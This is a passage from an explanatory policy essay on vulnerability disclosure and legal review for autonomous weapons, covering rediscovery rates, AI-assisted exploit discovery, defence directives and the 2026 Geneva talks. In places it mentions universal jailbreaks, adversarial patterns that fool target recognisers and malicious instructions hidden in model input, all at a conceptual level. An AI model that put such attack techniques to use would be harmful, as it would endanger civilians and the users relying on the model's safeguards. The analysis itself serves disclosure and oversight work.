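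The government could secretly repair its own drones and leave everyone else's vulnerable, but this would work only until the enemy recovered a repaired one. Enemy engineers could then compare its autopilot software with the public version, and the differences would lead them to the flaw. Himanshu Anand, a security researcher, did something similar with React, a widely used web framework. He used a language model to turn its published patches into a working exploit in 30 minutes, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Comparing compiled programs takes longer than comparing source code, but a patch on a weapon that crashes in enemy territory probably can't stay secret for years.

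For this autopilot, it would usually be better to prepare the patch privately with the developers, install it on friendly drones first, and publish within weeks. This gives up most of the flaw's value as a weapon. Keeping the flaw secret would be better if friendly forces used a different autopilot, or if an attack were so close that a few weeks of secrecy mattered more than the risk to civilian drones. Disclosure would again be better if a civilian aircraft with the flaw could fall on a crowd.

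### How soon somebody else finds it

The case for secrecy depends on how long it is likely to last. If others have a chance r of rediscovering a flaw each year, and that chance stays the same, the chance that they find it within t years is

1 − (1 − r)ᵗ.

Two studies from 2017 give different values of r. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, estimates about 5.7 percent a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, estimates 15 to 20 percent.

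| Chance of rediscovery in one year | Chance within five years | Time until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 25% | 11.8 years |
| 15% | 56% | 4.3 years |
| 20% | 67% | 3.1 years |
| 50% (hypothetical) | 97% | 1 year |

At the RAND rate, if a government kept one flaw secret for five years, probably nobody else would have found it. But if it kept ten unrelated flaws secret for that long, there would be a 95 percent chance that someone else had found at least one of them.

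The studies measured different things. Ablon and Bogart obtained a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits and checked how many of the underlying flaws had since become public. The collection's owners had chosen flaws worth building an exploit for, and perhaps ones they expected to last. Herr and colleagues counted how often two people separately reported the same flaw in browsers, the Android phone system and a widely used encryption library. Many people look for flaws in these programs to earn bounties, often with the same tools, so they are more likely to find the same ones.

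The RAND figure leaves out rivals who find a flaw and stay silent, which makes it too low for anyone worried about spies. Herr and colleagues could count only flaws that at least one person had reported, and those are probably easier to find than the average flaw, which pushes their figure up. Duplicate reports may also cluster soon after a program changes. If so, a flaw that has survived three years is less likely to be found in the fourth than the formula assumes.

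The lower rate seems a better guide to secret weapon software that few people can examine, at least until the enemy recovers a copy. The higher rate seems to fit an open-source autopilot better.

Both studies predate AI systems that find flaws by themselves. Easier searching raises the rate because more people can do it. If each searcher independently has a 1 percent chance of finding a given flaw in a year, the chance that at least one finds it is 6 percent with six searchers, 15 percent with 16, and 63 percent with 100.

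There are signs that this has begun. In April 2026 Anand reported a flaw in an online shop that let customers pay nothing, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. Hyunwoo Kim, who had found a flaw in the Linux kernel, agreed with distributors to keep it secret for five days so they could prepare patches. Other people independently found and published the same class of flaw within hours. According to The Decoder, no distributor had a patch ready when the details spread.

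People don't always need the most capable models to find flaws. Lawfare reported that Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, used older models and open-weight ones, which anybody can download and run, to rediscover bugs that Anthropic's Mythos had found. Provos is an expert and knew there were bugs to find, so a beginner with the same models might do much worse. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* mentions another researcher who found new vulnerabilities with Kimi K3, an open-weight model.

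These are anecdotes, and an online shop is much easier to probe than a missile. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2017 studies with current tools. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports Google figures in which newly published flaws more than doubled, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Exploited zero-days rose less, from about 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026. The researchers suggest that most of the growth in exploitation came from flaws that were already public. Neither figure measures how often two people find the same flaw.

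A higher rate of rediscovery would make even short delays riskier. If a government needs 60 days to patch its own drones before it publishes a flaw, the chance that somebody else finds the flaw in that time is under 3 percent at a rate of 15 percent a year, but about 32 percent at 90 percent a year. AI also helps makers find and repair flaws, so a secret flaw may lose its value even if no enemy discovers it. Both effects weaken the case for long secrecy. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the United States needs to change how it keeps flaws for offensive operations because AI will discover so many.

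### Contractors, allies and foreign buyers

A report of a flaw in a weapon has to reach whoever can repair it, which may be a company far down the supply chain. The company that assembled a drone may have bought the radio from one firm, which bought its message-handling code from another. If the government tells only the first company, the others may sell products with the same flaw to other customers, but telling all of them means more people know about it. Contracts can settle in advance who must pass on a report, how quickly, and who pays for the repair. Without such terms, a supplier may not want to look for flaws that it would have to fix at its own expense.

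Allies who fly the same drone also need to be told, particularly if their drones relay messages to American ones. But every extra recipient could leak the flaw, and CISA's joint advice warns of the same risk in embargoes with many participants. If each government had a 2 percent chance of leaking the flaw in a year, the chance of a leak would be 6 percent with three allies and 48 percent with all 32 members of NATO. Telling only the governments that use the weapon keeps the risk much lower and still reaches everyone who could act on the warning.

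OODA Loop reports that a task force of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute, has proposed extending the equities process internationally. Allies could then help decide what to do about flaws that affect their own hospitals and armies. They might also learn how American agencies attack certain products, and those agencies would probably resist sharing that. An ally could also have a commercial interest in the decision if the faulty product competed with one made by its own companies.

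Export customers are in a weaker position. The seller's own forces usually get patches first, and the export version may need separate tests. A seller that doubts the buyer will still be friendly in ten years may also keep quiet about a flaw in the buyer's drones, since the flaw could be useful later. The buyer can't easily detect this, because a seller who keeps quiet about a known flaw behaves just like one who hasn't found it.

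A buyer can ask for terms that make it harder for the seller to keep flaws secret. These might require the seller to tell the buyer about any flaw within a fixed number of days of telling its own forces, to give both the same patch at the same time, and to let the buyer's red team test the weapon. The terms should also cover the end of support, because armies keep weapons for decades. The abstract in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026) lists unsupported old systems among the growing risks. A country with few other suppliers may have to accept whatever terms the seller offers.

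The EU's Cyber Resilience Act gives buyers of commercial parts some help because it requires suppliers in the European Union to maintain a disclosure policy, as CISA's joint advice mentions. The Act exempts products made exclusively for defence, so it could apply to a commercial circuit board in a military drone but not to the drone itself.

### The people using the weapon

A commander with 1,000 vulnerable drones has to decide what to do before a patch exists. They need to know what the flaw could make the drones do, whether the enemy seems to know about it, how to avoid it and when a repair might arrive. They don't need the message that triggers it. For example, an order to load maps only by cable could protect the drones without revealing how the flaw works to a soldier who might be captured.

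The severity of a failure should probably matter more than its likelihood. If an enemy can only crash the drone, a commander under attack may reasonably keep using it and accept some losses. If the enemy can send it into a town, the people who would die have not agreed to that risk, and the commander should at least keep the drone away from populated areas. Grounding the fleet avoids both risks but may leave troops undefended. It may also tip off the enemy, who will notice that the drones have stopped coming and look for the reason.

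A government that keeps a flaw in a shared part secret makes this decision for its soldiers without telling them. If the board withholds the autopilot flaw so that the government can use it to crash enemy drones, it may also have to withhold it from the crews of 5,000 friendly drones, since thousands of warnings would be hard to keep secret. Those crews bear much of the risk that someone else will discover the flaw.

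### Reporting a flaw in a model

Existing disclosure channels already handle flaws in the ordinary software around learned models. Google counted 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026. Half of those disclosed in 2026 were in frameworks that coordinate AI agents. These look like familiar flaws, such as servers that don't check who is calling them, and a maker can patch them.

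No settled route exists for reporting flaws in a model itself. CISA lists AI among the technologies its disclosure programme covers, but a listing doesn't specify what a report should contain. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, asks whether programmes will accept universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a language model's safeguards on almost any subject. It also asks who would assess them and how long a finder should wait before publishing a flaw that affects everyone who uses the model.

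At a conference in April 2026, Lindsey Cerkovnik, who heads CISA's vulnerability response branch, said that AI companies "should be better represented" in the CVE programme. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) connects this with the programme's goal of adding to the 502 organisations that could assign CVE numbers. Better representation would help AI companies publish the many software flaws their models find, but it wouldn't settle whether a flaw in a model should get a CVE number.

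Other proposals go beyond CVE numbers. Shayne Longpre and colleagues, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), called for standard flaw reports, legal protection for outside testers, and a way to send each report to every company whose model might have the same flaw. The 2024 proposal for coordinated flaw disclosure would add an independent panel to settle disputes about whether a model's behaviour counts as a flaw.

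Because every model makes some mistakes, a useful report on a target recogniser needs figures for comparison. Suppose a finder puts a pattern on 200 trucks and the model misses 120. The report should also give the result for the same trucks with a plain square of the same size. If the model misses 110 of those, the pattern adds little, and the flaw is that almost any covering hides a truck. If it misses only 10, the pattern itself is causing most of the misses. The report should also state the exact version of the model, the camera, the range of distances and the light, so that others can check whether retraining has helped.

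Retraining rarely removes such a weakness completely, so a maker may have nothing to release when the deadline arrives. If told of the flaw, the army could still change how it uses the weapon, for example by requiring a second sensor to confirm a target. A rule for recognisers could therefore set one deadline for warning users and another for showing how much a new version has improved.

Many recognisers start from a public model, and its developer usually has no list of who has built on it. A weapons maker who asked for warnings would reveal which model the weapon uses and help the enemy choose where to look for flaws. A defence ministry could avoid this by privately checking every public report against its own records of what each weapon contains. Its testers could then try the reported pattern on the weapon's recogniser and tell only the programme office and the units that fly the weapon.

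## What military rules and international law require

A defence ministry that learns a certain pattern can defeat its weapon's recognition system still has to decide whether to keep flying the weapon. Military regulations and international law both affect that decision. Most of these rules call for evidence that a weapon works as intended, but they rarely specify how much evidence is enough to show that it can withstand an enemy's attempts to defeat it.

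### The American directive

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons directly addresses enemy interference. The version described here dates from January 2023, and an update ordered in June 2026, due by about September, could change any of its requirements.

Developers have to test a weapon's hardware and software in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries", enemies who change their methods in response to the weapon. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request input from an operator. A drone without a radio link can't contact one, so it has to stop by itself, perhaps with the help of a runtime monitor. Designers must also protect the weapon against tampering and cyber attack, in proportion to the harm that could result if it attacked the wrong target or outsiders took control of it. After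 any change, testers rerun software tests to check that critical safety features still work.

Senior officials review the evidence twice. Before formal development begins, the weapon must be approved by the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They consider, among other things, whether the design makes it unlikely that outsiders will gain control of the weapon and whether the test plans are adequate. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman, and the under secretary for acquisition examine the test results, which should cover possible enemy action.

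The directive sets no minimum standard for security. If a red team of four specialists tried for 60 days to redirect a drone and failed, the officials would have to decide whether 60 days was long enough.

Weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden attack do not need these reviews if a person supervises them. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has chosen are also exempt if they have no autonomous mode. A drone with last-mile autonomy could therefore skip the senior review, even though a flaw in its target recogniser might send it to the wrong vehicle. Exempt weapons must still undergo testing.

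The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews, but not the legal review, when the military need is urgent. Such a need is most likely to arise in wartime, when enemies also have wrecked weapons to study and a reason to exploit any flaw they find.

### Congress and the cyber risk process

Congress has mostly asked to be kept informed. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to report changes to the directive within 30 days, and the next year's act requires regular reports on which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The act for fiscal 2026 also requires it to notify Congress of waivers. Members can object, but the acts don't let them veto a weapon that has too little security evidence.

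The 2026 act also gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a department-wide AI security policy against threats such as model tampering, model theft, malicious instructions hidden in a model's input, and attacks through suppliers. It told the department to write security requirements for companies that supply AI. The named threats apply to a chatbot or a stored model file more than to a drone's camera, which an enemy can attack just by changing the scene in front of it.

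A weapon's ordinary software goes through a separate process for cyber risk. In September 2025 the Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace a framework that officials thought relied too much on checklists. It has five phases (design, build, test, onboarding and operations) and depends heavily on automated checks and continuous monitoring. Continuous monitoring suits a ground station much better than an attack drone that transmits nothing.

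An authorising official decides whether the military can accept the remaining risk, and can approve the system, approve it with conditions or refuse. Incomplete evidence is therefore one more risk to weigh and doesn't automatically bar the system from use. For example, the Army continued with its NGC2 battlefield network after Gabriele Chiulli, an authorising official, rated the prototype "very high risk" in 2025.

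### Britain's rules on dependable AI

The British Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It covers AI throughout defence, so the same rules apply to a program that orders spare parts and to one that recognises targets. It implements principles from 2022, one of which requires AI systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". The word "demonstrably" means that the people who want to use a system must prove it meets this standard.

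Each part of the UK Ministry of Defence has a senior officer responsible for AI. Teams must assess their projects' ethical risks, and the most serious cases go to more senior decision-makers. British military suppliers also have long experience of writing safety cases, a type of assurance case. A safety case is a natural place for a team to state which enemy it assumed and what would happen if that assumption were wrong.

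The American directive is more specific about autonomous weapons because it states who must approve them and at what stages. The British approach is better suited to a system that keeps changing because teams must maintain their evidence throughout the system's life. Neither sets a figure for how well a recogniser must resist attack, and both leave that judgement to the ministry that wants the weapon.

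### The legal review of a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires any state party that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Türkiye has not joined either. According to an automatic United Nations transcript from September 2026, it said that each state conducts legal reviews under its own obligations.

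A reviewer first checks whether a treaty bans the weapon outright and whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering. They then ask whether soldiers can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. For an autonomous weapon, the answer depends largely on test results, which lawyers have to get from engineers. A lawyer may treat a recogniser's failure rate like the scatter of artillery shells, but that rate no longer holds once an enemy chooses what the recogniser sees.

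States generally interpret the duty to review new weapons as covering a weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. Rifles are lawful even though a soldier can fire one at a civilian. Hijacking is harder to dismiss as misuse when an army buys a drone for a war in which the enemy jams and spoofs drones and collects their wrecks every day, because the army then expects to use the drone under enemy interference.

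Under Article 36, the state that wants the weapon also reviews it. The state doesn't have to publish the review, and no outside body checks the result. Article 36 also sets no rule for incomplete security evidence. A careful reviewer could ask for another test or approve the weapon with limits, such as a ban on flights near towns, but a less careful one could assume that the software works.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute treated procurement as the stage at which states conduct legal reviews and assurance, in a briefing listed on the UN disarmament office's page for the Geneva meeting (UNODA, 2026). The buyer can still demand source code and test data at that stage, but the weapon may receive new software every month afterwards. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, the group of governmental experts that has discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva, proposed a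 further review for any change that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets. This would clearly cover a new recogniser, but it might not cover a small change to the message parser, even one that let an enemy take over the drone.

### Using a weapon with a known flaw

Suppose an army discovers that a certain altitude reading causes errors in both navigation programs on its drone. An enemy who produced that reading could divert the drone by a kilometre, from a fuel depot to a housing estate. The repair will take three months, and a commander wants to attack the depot tonight.

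The rules on distinction and precautions matter most. Distinction means that an army may attack only military targets, and may not use a weapon that it can't direct at one or whose effects it can't limit as the law requires. The rules on precautions require it to do everything feasible to check its target and to choose a weapon and method that minimize harm to civilians. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones.

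One answer is that these rules don't forbid the attack, because a flaw that only an enemy can trigger doesn't make a weapon indiscriminate. The commander is aiming at a depot, and the drone can hit it. On this view, any strike on the estate would be the enemy's deliberate act. Armies have long used equipment that an enemy might capture and turn on civilians.

The opposing view is that an army using a weapon with a known security flaw no longer controls where the weapon goes, and knows this. The 2025 draft from Geneva would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) connects this prohibition, and a requirement that such weapons operate predictably and reliably, to the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. The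 paper does not discuss hacking, so applying its argument to a known security flaw goes beyond what the ICRC said.

A third answer relies on precautions. Using the drone could still be lawful in some places, but the commander has to take the flaw into account, as they would a faulty fuse in a bomb. Whether they may use the drone depends on how likely the enemy is to exploit the flaw, who lives nearby and what else could do the job.

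| Situation near civilians | The enemy's act is the enemy's responsibility | A known flaw makes the weapon indiscriminate | The flaw is a matter for precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in the army knows of the flaw | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful, if the army tested with reasonable care |
| The army knows, and a piloted drone could do the job | Lawful | Unlawful | Probably unlawful |
| The army knows, and no other weapon is available | Lawful | Unlawful | Depends on the risk and the target's importance |
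| The enemy has already used the flaw | Lawful | Unlawful | Very hard to justify |

The first answer has a serious weakness because, under Additional Protocol I, one side's violations don't release the other from its duties to civilians, including its duty to take precautions. The enemy's crime therefore can't by itself excuse a commander who could have prevented it by choosing another weapon. The second answer goes too far. Most weapons with software contain some known flaw, so a strict version would ban nearly all of them. The third seems the most faithful to the rules, though it leaves much to the commander's judgement.

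The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance on each flight that the enemy uses the flaw, and that 30 civilians would die if it did. The expected toll is 0.6 deaths per flight. A commander might think that acceptable for an important depot, but lawyers could disagree about whether harm that an enemy deliberately causes counts as incidental at all.

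Over a campaign of 100 flights, the chance of at least one strike on the estate is 87 percent if the chances on each flight are independent. But the main uncertainty may be whether the enemy knows about the flaw, which would make the flights dependent on each other. The first hijacking would then give the commander reason to think another is much more likely. An army that has no way to detect that first hijacking has a weaker claim to have taken every feasible precaution.

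### Who knew, and who is responsible

Armed forces are legally judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time of an attack. If nobody could have been expected to find a zero-day in a weapon, its existence doesn't make the attack unlawful. An army can't rely on this rule if it skipped the tests that would have found the flaw.

A harder case arises when an intelligence agency keeps a flaw secret through the equities process while an army unit unknowingly flies drones that contain it. The commander could truthfully say they had no warning, which would matter in a criminal trial. The state has a weaker defense because both the agency and the unit belong to it. Someone could argue that the state failed to take a feasible precaution, because it could have kept the drones away from towns without explaining why.

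If the enemy hijacks a drone and sends it into the estate, the enemy has directed the attack and its state is responsible for what its forces did. The people who deliberately targeted civilians may be guilty of a war crime. If independent hackers did it, a state is generally responsible only if it instructed, directed or controlled them, or later adopted the act as its own. Investigators may struggle to prove any of this if the explosion destroyed the drone's computer.

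The owner could still be responsible for its own failure. The closest precedent may be the Corfu Channel case of 1949, which arose after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. The International Court of Justice did not establish who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. The comparison is loose because the case concerned a state's duty in its own waters in peacetime, but it shows that a state can be responsible for ignoring a known danger even if someone else created it.

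Individuals on the owner's side are harder to convict. A commander who hoped the enemy wouldn't find the flaw did not intend to kill civilians, and courts have differed on whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. A programmer who forgot a length check is even further from the required state of mind. When many people each had a small part in overlooking a flaw, the state may be the only party the law can realistically hold responsible.

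### What the Geneva experts agreed

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which bans or restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. It has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. In 2019 the parties adopted 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under one of them, states that develop or acquire such weapons should consider physical security, safeguards that include "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing", and the risk that terrorists might obtain the weapons. A state satisfies the principle by considering these matters and doesn't have to show anyone the result.

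The expert group's draft of December 2025 was much more detailed, but it had no clause on hacking or spoofing. Several of its measures would still limit the damage from an exploit. Under the draft, states should restrict a weapon's types of target, duration, area and number of attacks. They should be able to deactivate the weapon in time or build in a mechanism that makes it destroy or disable itself. They should test it before any deployment, including through realistic simulations, and afterwards they must have effective ways to investigate incidents that may have broken the law.

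Some of these measures are poorly suited to security. The draft would stop a weapon's own software from significantly changing the mission's limits without human intervention. This clause seems to have been written for machine learning, and it doesn't clearly cover an enemy who loads a new mission file, because that is also human intervention. A remote shutdown also gives an intruder another function to attack. Most of the measures use the word "should". In its statement *Box IV* (2026), the campaign group Stop Killer Robots objected to a phrase that separated the section on reviews and testing from states' legal obligations, because the group wanted a binding instrument.

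By July 2026 the draft was stronger. According to the ICRC, it required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and to be tested in realistic and variable environments. Each requirement could have helped with security. A buyer could have asked whether a recogniser stays reliable under attack, and a traceable decision would help investigators tell a malfunction from an exploit.

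The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the 3 September session, records the chair explaining that some delegations disliked these terms because they saw no agreed meaning for them in the laws of war. The chair kept the paragraph and added definitions. He also softened another requirement, so that states would have to ensure that a weapon's abilities and limits can be understood, not that people understand them. He removed a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters because some states rejected "shall" as treaty language and "should" might have weakened existing duties. Armenia regretted that the revision did not address the risk of weapons passing to unauthorised users, which the 2019 principle had at least mentioned.

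Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text also dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and to design and development. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. The organisation campaigns for a treaty, but Austria's delegate also complained afterwards of important deletions and last-minute changes. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States wanted flexibility, including on human judgement, and that both it and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules.

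The group formally adopted the report on 4 September. According to the chair's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a later meeting, the report still contains measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life and a requirement that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. Neither his summary nor Human Rights Watch's account mentions a safeguard against hacking, so the 2019 principle may remain the group's clearest statement on the subject.

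The result was weak despite broad support for rules. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states that wanted to negotiate on the basis of the draft, including 70 parties to the convention. Those 70 are a majority of the parties, but they can't overrule an objection. Russia told the later meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own form of human control.

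The review conference of 16–20 November 2026 gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026, and in a General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had supported negotiations. The A News report on the new mandate mentions no security requirement. The ICRC again asked for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. The experts would have to decide whether such a ban covers a drone that behaves predictably in every test and becomes unpredictable only when an enemy attacks it.

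### Why states resist inspection of code

A rule on security would be easier to trust if outsiders could check whether states followed it. Before the September text was adopted, Türkiye stated for the record that it should not be read as requiring states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. The 2025 draft had already limited even voluntary exchanges of experience with legal reviews, to respect national security and commercial secrets.

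States have good reasons to refuse to let inspectors read a weapon's code. An inspector who can read it can also look for vulnerabilities, and would have no duty to report them to the owner unless a treaty created one. The code may also reveal which targets the weapon ranks highest and what makes it abort an attack. RAND's experiments on attackers with different levels of knowledge suggest that a model's weights would help an enemy design patterns that fool it. Contractors would worry that rivals could copy their work. But a state with something to hide could give the same reasons, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether they were sincere.

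Inspection would also prove less for software than for missiles. An inspector can count missiles in their silos and count them again a year later, but a drone's owner can replace its software minutes after the inspector leaves.

Cryptography offers a partial answer. A program can turn a software file into a short number called a hash. Changing a single character in the file gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A state could deposit the hash of its approved software with a neutral body without revealing the software. If one of its drones later hit civilians, investigators who recovered the drone's storage could calculate the hash of the software on it and check whether it was the approved version.

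A match between the drone's stored file and the approved version would not show that the approved version was secure. It also would not rule out an attack, because an exploit that ran only in the drone's temporary memory would leave the stored file unchanged.
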